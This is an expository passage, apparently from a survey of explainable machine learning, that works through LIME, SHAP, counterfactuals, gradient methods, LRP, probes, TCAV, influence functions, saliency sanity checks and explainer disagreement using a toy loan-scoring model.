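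Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their approach. A surrogate built from patches of an image cannot explain a model that labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", because the sepia tone is not confined to any one patch. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

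### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. An older idea from game theory could remove that judgement by dividing credit fairly. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley showed how to divide a team's winnings among its players. The players join one at a time, and each gets the amount they add to the winnings. Since this amount depends on who joined earlier, Shapley averaged it over all possible orders.

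To apply this to a model, treat the features as players and the output as winnings. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

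If an absent feature counts as a "no", applicant A's starting point is the all-zero form, which scores 0. The three features can be added in six orders. Low debt adds one point in every order. A stable income adds two points in the three orders where it comes before the long credit history and four in the three where it comes after, for an average of 3. The credit history adds two points when it comes after income and none when it comes before, for an average of 1. A's Shapley values are therefore (3, 1, 1), which sum to her score of 5. B has only a stable income, so his values are (2, 0, 0).

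A's Shapley values equal the average effects from partial dependence, but the two methods measure different things. Credit history gets 1 in the partial dependence calculation because half of all applicants have a stable income. In the Shapley calculation, it gets 1 because income is added first in half of the orders, so it would still get 1 if nearly every applicant had a stable income.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and several other methods have the same form. Each gives every feature a number and adds the numbers to a starting value to approximate the output. The paper lists three properties that such an attribution should have:

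- Local accuracy: the numbers and the starting value add up exactly to the model's output.
- Missingness: an absent feature gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once "absent" is defined, only the Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual weights violate local accuracy, consistency or both, as the 2.08 for B illustrates. Shapley values had already been used in machine learning. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace this use to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who explained single classifications with Shapley values and sampled feature sets to save time. *A Unified Approach* added the common framework, the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and faster ways to calculate the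 values.

One of these, Kernel SHAP, runs LIME's regression with different weights. A set of k features out of d gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. On the loan model, the six sets in between all get a weight of 1/3, and the best fit for A is again (3, 1, 1). The method needs only inputs and outputs. An exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so in practice Kernel SHAP samples the sets. A later variant, TreeSHAP, gives exact values for collections of decision trees in a reasonable time, but it does so by reading the trees, so it is no longer a black-box method.

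In user studies, Lundberg and Lee found that SHAP values agreed with human intuition better than some rival methods. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, that is evidence of plausibility. The case for faithfulness rests on the three properties, which concern how credit is assigned more than how the model works. The formula 3a + b + c, which has no interaction, would give A the same values of 3, 1 and 1. The Shapley–Taylor index extends the method to give credit to pairs of features as well. On the loan model, with the all-zero form as the starting point, it gives exactly the coefficients of the bank's formula: 2 to income, 1 to low debt, 0 to credit history alone, and 2 to income and credit history together.

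### Counterfactual explanations

B's attribution of (2, 0, 0) means that his income earned him two points and nothing else earned him any. He can't learn from it how to get a loan, because his debt and credit history already have their "absent" values, so the calculation compares only his own form with the all-zero form. A bank that would refuse B even with low debt and a long history could give these two forms the same scores as this bank does, and B would receive the same explanation.

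*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that names some variables and their values, and gives other values at which the model would have returned a different output if everything else had stayed constant. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. In one example, an applicant is told, "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000," and that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Producing such an explanation means searching for the nearest input that gives the desired output, which requires only black-box access.

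For B, it takes two queries. He would have scored 3 with low debt or 4 with a long credit history, and either score is enough for approval. Each counterfactual changes only one answer, so both are minimal. For A, the only single change that leads to a refusal is losing her stable income. An applicant with heavy debt, a short history and no stable income would have to change two answers to be approved, one of which must be income.

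Wachter and colleagues argue that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better result. None of these requires knowing the system's internal logic, which can involve millions of variables and which companies want to keep secret. The paper appeared during a debate over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, contains a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues held that it contains no legally binding right, but proposed that companies give people counterfactuals anyway, for favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones. Eight years later, the Court of Justice suggested something close to counterfactuals in the Austrian credit case.

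The "nearest" counterfactual is hard to define. Paying off his debts and waiting several years for a longer credit history would each change one answer on B's form, so counting changed answers doesn't show which change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues don't recommend a particular measure of distance. They suggest giving people several varied counterfactuals and taking into account which features a person can change. They also note that a counterfactual describes the model and doesn't rely on assumptions about cause and effect in the world. If B has to leave his job and cash in a pension to pay off his debts, his income may no longer count as stable, and the model may still reject him. One remedy they propose is to calculate combined changes, such as a new income along with the career that would provide it.

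The explainer can also choose which counterfactual to give. The bank could truthfully tell B only about his credit history, which he can do little about this year, and not mention his debt. Both counterfactuals are local, so B can learn nothing from them about other applicants.

### Baselines, samples and impossible people

In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey trace many known problems with attribution to five choices that users rarely see. These are how the method defines a feature's absence, which reference input it compares with, which path it follows from the reference to the actual input, how it alters inputs, and how it passes credit back through a network. The path and the credit rule matter mostly for methods that use a network's internals. The other three affect the black-box methods and change the loan model's explanations considerably.

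The choice of reference input, or baseline, has the most visible effect. Here are the Shapley values for (a, b, c) under three baselines. The baseline in the middle row replaces absent features with values drawn at random from the eight equally common forms.

| Baseline | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| "No" to everything | (3, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Average over all eight forms | (1.75, 0.5, 0.75) | (1.25, −0.5, −0.75) |
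| "Yes" to everything | (0, 0, 0) | (0, −1, −2) |

Every row is correct. The first compares B with someone who has nothing in their favour, so it lists only factors in B's favour. In the last, which compares B with A, B's income contributes nothing, and his debt and credit history account for the whole three-point gap. A reader could easily misread the first row as saying that debt and credit history played no part.

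Sarpong and Commey hold that this dependence is a fault only if the baseline goes unreported or if someone presents one attribution as the definitive answer. Otherwise, they argue, attributions from different baselines are correct answers to different questions. That is reasonable for a researcher who picks the baseline, but B doesn't pick it, and the bank has an interest in which comparison he sees.

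Shapley values also depend on which output is explained. If the bank releases only verdicts, an explainer can still calculate them by counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. With the all-zero baseline, A gets 2/3 for income and 1/6 for each of the other two features. B gets zero for every feature because the model refuses both his form and the baseline, so there is no difference to explain.

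Estimating a Shapley value from a random sample of orders adds noise. A's credit history adds either 0 or 2 points in any one order of arrival, and its Shapley value of 1 is the average over all orders. An estimate from 100 random orders will typically miss by about 0.1, and one from 10 orders by about 0.3. LIME also draws its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. More samples reduce this sort of error but require more queries.

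A harder problem to fix is that altered inputs may be unlike anything the model was built for. Suppose everyone with a long credit history also has a stable income. Then the formula 2a + b + 2c gives every real applicant the same score as the bank's 2a + b + 2ac. Yet A's Shapley values from the all-zero baseline are (2, 1, 2) under the first formula and (3, 1, 1) under the second. The difference comes entirely from forms with a long history and no stable income, which no real person would submit.

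An alternative is to fill in an absent feature with the values it usually has given the features that are present. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way, but to simplify the calculation they offered an approximation that treats features as independent, which Kernel SHAP uses by default. The original definition can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Suppose income and credit history always go together and a bank's formula is 2a, where a is income. Knowing a person's credit history tells you their income, so the two features share the credit equally. Sarpong and Commey report that experts disagree on which definition to prefer. Janzing and colleagues favour the independent version for almost all uses because it reflects what the model does with each feature. Aas and colleagues, who work on financial risk, reject it because it runs the model on implausible people.

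Implausible queries also let a dishonest developer hide discrimination. As Sarpong and Commey describe, Slack and colleagues showed that one can train a model to discriminate against real people but give unbiased outputs on the artificial inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP produce. Because most of the explainer's queries then get unbiased answers, the model looks fair in the explanation. Restricting the queries to realistic inputs closes this gap, but it takes another model to decide what is realistic, and someone has to check that model too. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that no explanation made after the fact from black-box access can certify that a model reasons fairly. Unfairness, like the failures that Casper and colleagues discuss, is easier to prove than to rule out. If two forms differ only in the applicant's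 ethnicity and get different verdicts, that shows unfairness regardless of the explainer's output.

### What no attribution can guarantee

These choices can lead methods to disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey consider such disagreement uninformative about the model unless the methods share the same baseline and other choices. For example, LIME gives 2.4, 1 and 1.6 for B while SHAP gives 2, 0 and 0, because LIME estimates the effect of changes and SHAP divides up points already earned.

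Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that some of the problems would remain even if everyone agreed on those choices. Their results cover methods that, like SHAP, are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, and linear if its attribution for a sum of models is the sum of its attributions for each. For families of models as flexible as neural networks, a user who relies on such a method to infer how the model behaves near the input can do no better than random guessing.

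An example with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose an applicant's income is t = 2 and the baseline is t = 0. In the first model, the score equals t. In the second, it rises from 0 to 3 at t = 1, then falls by one point for each further unit of income. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 2 to the applicant, so completeness requires both attributions to income to be 2. But a raise to t = 2.5 increases the score to 2.5 under the first model and lowers it to 1.5 under the second. An applicant who took the positive attribution to mean that more income would help would be wrong under the second model.

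The theorems assume continuous inputs, so they don't apply to the loan model with its yes/no answers. They also require a family of models flexible enough to change shape near the input while compensating elsewhere. Plain weighted sums can't do this, and for them an attribution does reveal the direction of each effect. The theorems show that SHAP can mislead about a neural network without any sign of this in the attribution, but not that it misleads about every network. LIME with its usual weights is not complete, so the theorem Bilodeau and colleagues proved doesn't cover it. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe the result too broadly when they summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

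They advise deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model about it repeatedly. The applicant above can settle the matter with one query at t = 2.5. B needs two queries to find both of his ways to get a loan, fewer than it takes to calculate a full set of Shapley values for A. But a direct query answers only the question asked, so someone who doesn't yet know what to ask may still want an attribution to suggest what to test.

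*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit for features that are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. If low debt and a long credit history always came together in the bank's records, the formulas 2b + c and b + 2c would fit past loans equally well. The formulas rank the two features in opposite orders, and which one the bank ended up with might depend on chance in training. A ranking that is faithful to the bank's current model will flip if retraining produces the other formula, while a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of the two models. Avoiding both problems requires leaving the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The core proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean. The paper recommends averaging SHAP values over many retrained models. In this example, averaging gives low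 debt and a long history equal importance, which is a fair summary of what the records support but not a faithful account of the particular model that refused someone.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish attributions. Researchers who follow it state, among other things, exactly which output they are explaining, what counts as a feature, which baseline they used, what "absent" means, how many samples they drew, and which known failures might apply. They also include at least one check that the attribution changes when the model does, and at least one measure of faithfulness. A bank that followed the checklist would have to tell B that his (2, 0, 0) explains his score, not his refusal, and compares him with an applicant who answered "no" to every question.

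## Explaining a model with access to its internals, 2013 to 2020

A black-box explainer may need thousands of queries to explain one prediction. With white-box access, a single backward pass through a neural network shows how sensitive the output is to every part of the input. The explainer can also read the network's activations, which queries cannot reveal. Researchers built explanation methods on both the backward pass and the activations, but many of the best-known methods used only the backward pass and, like LIME and SHAP, produced a score for each input feature.

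### Gradients

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works back from the output through the layers to calculate how much each weight affects the output. In an image classifier, continuing back to the input gives the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used these gradients to make saliency maps, images in which the brightest pixels are those that most affect a classification.

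In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but near a given image I₀ a linear function approximates the score S that it gives to a class:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient ∂S/∂I at I₀

One backward pass gives w, and the map shows the absolute value of each pixel's entry in w. Simonyan and colleagues expected bright pixels to coincide with the object, and they entered a system based on the maps in a 2013 competition for locating objects. The system hadn't been trained on the positions of objects. Its error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The maps are clearly related to where objects are, but that doesn't establish that they show what the network relied on.

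The same paper describes a global method. It starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score for a class, while penalizing extreme pixel values. The resulting picture represents what the network associates with the class in general and doesn't depend on any particular photograph.

To apply gradients to the loan model, we have to treat its yes/no features as continuous variables. The score 2a + b + 2ac changes at a rate of 2 + 2c with income (a), 1 with low debt (b) and 2a with credit history (c). The gradient is therefore (4, 1, 2) for A and (2, 1, 2) for B, who can learn from it that low debt or a long credit history would raise his score.

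These values measure how sensitive the score is to each input, but A may want to know where her points came from. A common approach is to multiply each entry of the gradient by the value of its input. All A's inputs are 1, so gradient times input again gives (4, 1, 2). This sums to 7, although her score is 5. The two points from the term 2ac are counted twice, once under income and once under credit history, because she would lose both points if either input were 0.

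### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out another problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which arises when an output levels off. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as income goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. For an applicant with an income of 2, the gradient is zero, so income gets no credit even though the score depends only on income.

Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients at every point on a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

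IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For A, with a baseline of zero for every feature, the point at α is (α, α, α). The gradient there is (2 + 2α, 1, 2α), and integrating each entry from 0 to 1 gives (3, 1, 1).

These attributions sum to 5, the difference between A's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, holds for any differentiable model. It follows from the same theorem of calculus that gives a total distance from a record of speeds. Completeness also fixes the problem of the levelled-off income, which now gets the full point. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 gradients.

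The result depends on using a straight line. If A's income rises from 0 to 1 before her credit history does, she gets (2, 1, 2), and if her history rises first, she gets (4, 1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Shapley values don't require choosing a path because they average over all the orders in which features can change. For A, this gives the same answer as the straight line, but the two methods can differ. If a model outputs the smaller of two numbers and is given 1 and 3, integrated gradients from zero assigns all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

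Integrated gradients is complete and linear, so Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to it, as it does to SHAP. A positive attribution to income doesn't guarantee that a little more income would help.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends the score itself back through the network instead of a gradient. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same in every layer, so that the relevances of the pixels add up to the output. Many rules satisfy this requirement. In the basic one, a unit k with relevance Rₖ passes back to each unit i that feeds it

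Rₖ · zᵢₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ

where zᵢₖ is what unit i contributed to k, its activation times the weight of the connection. The rule breaks down if the contributions add up to zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to tissue samples, therefore uses a version with a small extra term in the denominator.

The loan model can again be written as a network with an output of 2a + b + 2h, where the hidden unit h outputs a + c − 1 if that is positive and zero otherwise. A's output of 5 is passed back as 2 to income, 1 to low debt and 2 to h. Unit h received equal contributions from income and credit history, so it passes 1 to each. The constant −1 gets no share. A's final relevances are 3 for income, 1 for low debt and 1 for credit history.

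| Method | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (3, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| LRP | (3, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |

### White-box methods that explain decisions

Every row of this table is a decision explanation. It assigns numbers to A's and B's answers but omits the steps the model used to combine them. White-box access lets the explainer read the model's internals, but it doesn't determine what the explanation is about.

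White-box access mainly saves time when computing gradients. An explainer with access only to scores could estimate A's gradient by slightly changing one of her answers at a time and querying the model after each change. That takes three extra queries for a loan form and 10,000 for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, whereas backpropagation needs one pass.

Sundararajan and colleagues go further and require implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however they are built. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that such attributions must ignore all aspects of the implementation. The requirement makes sense for crediting inputs, but it rules out a process explanation. The bank's program might compute 2a + b + 2ac or 2a(1 + c) + b, and integrated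 gradients gives the same attributions either way.

LRP does not meet this requirement. Suppose a second network computes a − ¼ and c − ¾ in separate units, and h then adds them. Its output is the same as the first network's for every input, but for A the two units contribute ¾ and ¼ to h, so LRP now gives her (3.5, 1, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues regard such differences as a defect. For an applicant they surely are one, since her explanation depends on arbitrary constants. A developer might welcome some sensitivity to how the network is built, but couldn't tell from these three numbers what changed.

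The relevances that LRP assigns on its way back through the network are more informative about the process. In A's case, 2 of her 5 points passed through h, the unit that combines income and credit history. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, for text classifiers, that the relevances in every intermediate layer add up to the score. Users who look only at the final heat map discard these intermediate relevances. A developer who keeps them still has to find out what h responds to. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) had already addressed that problem in image networks with a technique that shows which inputs activate a given part of any layer.

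### Probing classifiers

A probing classifier, or probe, tests whether a property of the input can be read from a network's activations. A researcher runs many labelled examples through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small model, usually linear, to predict the labels from those activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio applied linear probes to the intermediate layers of neural networks in 2016. A probe's result covers a whole set of examples and describes the network's internals, so it is closer to a global process explanation than anything in the table above is.

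Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained such classifiers on image networks and compared their accuracy by layer. Accuracy was high for colours at every layer, while for objects and people it rose in the higher layers. This fits the view that lower layers detect simple features and higher layers combine them.

High accuracy shows that the information is present at a layer, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the bank's form also asks for the applicant's sex, and one hidden unit copies the answer but has a weight of zero on its connection to the output. A probe would recover the applicant's sex perfectly, although changing that answer never changes the score.

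A probe may also succeed through a correlation. If nearly everyone with a long credit history is over forty, a probe can predict age from the unit that holds credit history, even in a model that has never received anyone's age. Or the probe may compute the property itself. A linear classifier can detect that an applicant has both a stable income and a long history by checking whether a + c exceeds 1.5, so it would succeed on the raw form, before the model has combined any of the inputs.

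A linear probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the probe can miss information that is present. For example, the values of a and c determine whether exactly one of them is "yes", but no linear probe can read this from them. Kim and colleagues therefore treat a linear classifier's accuracy as only a lower bound on what a layer has learned. To find out whether a network uses some information, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes. Later work on circuits and activation patching does this directly.

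### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues made some progress towards this with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To find out whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.

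The method then calculates how the zebra score would change if the activations for a picture x moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the activations at the layer, and h for the part of the network from that layer to the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. It therefore describes a whole class of inputs, unlike a saliency map, which describes one picture.

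In the loan model, we can treat the three features as the layer and each feature's axis as a concept. For all three forms that the bank approves, the model's score rises with income, low debt and credit history, so each concept gets a TCAV score of 1. Income has by far the largest effect, but the TCAV score doesn't show this because it counts only the signs of the effects. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could include their sizes.

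Random pictures also yield a vector, so the method includes a significance test. The user repeats the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and rejects the concept unless the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of a widely used image network, "dotted" seemed important for zebras until this test eliminated it. Concepts that passed included stripes for zebras and red for fire engines, but also "female" for aprons. Stripes had their influence in earlier layers, while the influence of a racial concept associated with ping-pong balls grew towards the output. These results give limited information about the process, since they show only where in the computation a concept has an effect.

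To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each on data with a different share of wrong captions. They then removed the captions and measured the loss of accuracy to tell whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. They also showed 50 people saliency maps from two of the networks, made with integrated gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. People correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

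Like probes, TCAV can confuse concepts that tend to occur together. In the bank where age and credit history are correlated, the vector for "over forty" would point along credit history, and TCAV would indicate that the model is sensitive to age. The bank's regulator might still find that useful, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model represents age separately.

A network that graded diabetic eye disease often classified mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that, in mild cases, the network was giving weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

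### Influence functions

The methods so far take the trained model as given. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask which training examples are responsible for a prediction. A direct way to find out is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for every example would be far too slow. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. If L is the loss (the error that training minimises), removing example z from n examples changes the loss on a test case t by roughly

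(1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it reflects how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters.

In a simple case, a bank predicts that every applicant will repay with the same probability θ, and chooses θ to minimise the average of ½(θ − y)² over its past customers, where y is 1 for a customer who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted. If 75 of 100 customers repaid, θ is 0.75. H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing one defaulter will raise θ by 0.75/100, or 0.0075. The true rise, to 75/99, is 0.0076. With only four customers, three of whom repaid, the formula predicts a rise of 0.19 but the true rise is 0.25, because the approximation is good only when each example makes a small difference.

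Koh and Liang checked the method's predictions by retraining the models. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a neural network that had not finished training, which violates the method's assumptions, the correlation was still 0.86. That network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is weak evidence that the method works on large models.

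In another experiment, they trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which of them would return to hospital. They deliberately distorted the data by leaving only four children in it, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified other children. The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. Influence functions showed that, for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples.

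Influence functions are local, because they start from one prediction, but they explain it through training examples instead of features. They require gradients and the training data, so an auditor needs both white-box access and what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. They can also reveal differences between models that make the same decision. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that correctly recognised the same picture of a fish. One relied on training images with similar pixels. For the other, a neural network, some of the most helpful training images showed dogs. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) later applied the method to language models.

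### Randomising the model

By 2018, researchers had many ways to make saliency maps and often judged them by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests based on the idea that a map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is absent.

The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output down to the input, and compares the new maps with the original. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network, which has to memorise them. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than chance on new images. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the diagnoses are randomly assigned, the map explains nothing about the link between scans and diagnoses. They tested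 three network designs on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the outputs of the last convolutional layer and shows the result as a coarse map. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using a trained model. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, also failed.

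With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero once the test took signs into account. B's form shows why the outline survives. His inputs are (1, 0, 0), so gradient times input gives zero for debt and credit history whatever the weights are. Randomizing the weights may change the size or sign of the income score, but a map of absolute values, rescaled to the same brightness, will look identical. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirms that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map, and also finds that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

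### Replies to the sanity checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorted the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so good maps of a trained network and an untrained one may both highlight it. They built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Maps from the trained network highlighted that object, while maps from an untrained network highlighted both. This held for Guided Backpropagation as well as for plain gradients, so Guided Backpropagation's maps do depend on the model in at least some tasks.

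Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise a more fundamental objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They show that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because it never resembles the previous map. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they score well. Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, no change above them can make the grass affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomisation.

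Binder and colleagues also ran a different test, which blurs the parts of an image that a method ranks as important and measures the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients. Five of the paper's six authors had helped to create LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome. A weakness of this test, which Sundararajan and colleagues had noted, is that the network's output score may fall simply because the network has never seen images altered in this way.

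Passing the sanity checks is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because noise can pass them too. A failure is a reason for suspicion, but it may be due to the task or to lower layers whose weights were not randomised. The checks have nevertheless become routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, uses weight randomisation to test a new image classifier that produces its own maps. The checks have also prompted fixes to existing methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients for all possible labels instead of only the chosen one, which lets gradient times input and LRP pass.

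Other papers have tried to explain the failures. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) attributes them to the modified backpropagation rules, and notes that plain gradients and black-box methods don't have this particular problem. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that maps made with such rules show the input information that a decision uses, and that people are wrong to read them as importance scores.

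### How often explanations disagree

Different explanation methods can give conflicting results for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often run into disagreements. The interviewees minded when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

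Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures of agreement and applied them to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. The data covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that classified defendants by risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on the loan data, which had more features, and stronger still on text. When the methods ranked the 11 most important words in a news article, most pairs put fewer than one in ten in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had one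 of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement reflects different aims rather than error, as it did between LIME and SHAP on B's form. On the defendants' data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. B's results fall into the same two groups, (2, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 0). Different aims don't explain all of the disagreement, however. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP both divide up credit for an output, yet on text integrated gradients agreed less with Kernel SHAP than with the other gradient methods.

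In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people who worked with or studied machine learning pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When Kernel SHAP was one of the two, they chose it about two thirds of the time. When asked how they resolve such disagreements in their own work, 86% gave answers that amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

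*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds by changing the model, making agreement between explainers an additional training goal. This spares users conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Simplifying a model to get agreement can also change its decisions. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP with a baseline of zero always give the same result for a plain weighted sum such as 3a + b + c. A bank could therefore remove the disagreement about A by dropping the interaction between income and credit history, but B's score would then rise from 2 to 3, and he would get his loan.

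## Models designed to explain themselves, 2016 to 2020

Some researchers designed models to need no separate explainer. The term "self-explaining" covers two quite different designs. One is a model small enough for a person to read in full, such as a short list of rules, a scorecard or the loan formula 2a + b + 2ac. The other is a large neural network that produces an explanation along with each output. Its explanations are local, and much of its computation is as hard to read as any other network's. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts such networks into five families, by whether they explain through attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or rules.

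### Rationale extraction

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a text classifier into two networks. The generator reads the whole text and selects a few words, called the rationale. The encoder receives only those words and makes the prediction. Training minimises

(prediction − true value)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches between selected and unselected words)

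The second term keeps the rationale short, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words. The generator learns without examples of good rationales.

Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In about 1,000 reviews, people had marked which sentences discussed which aspect. For appearance, the generator selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences about appearance. The corresponding figure was 80.6% for an attention-based network and 38.3% for a simple linear classifier. Predictions from the few selected words were nearly as accurate as predictions from the full text.

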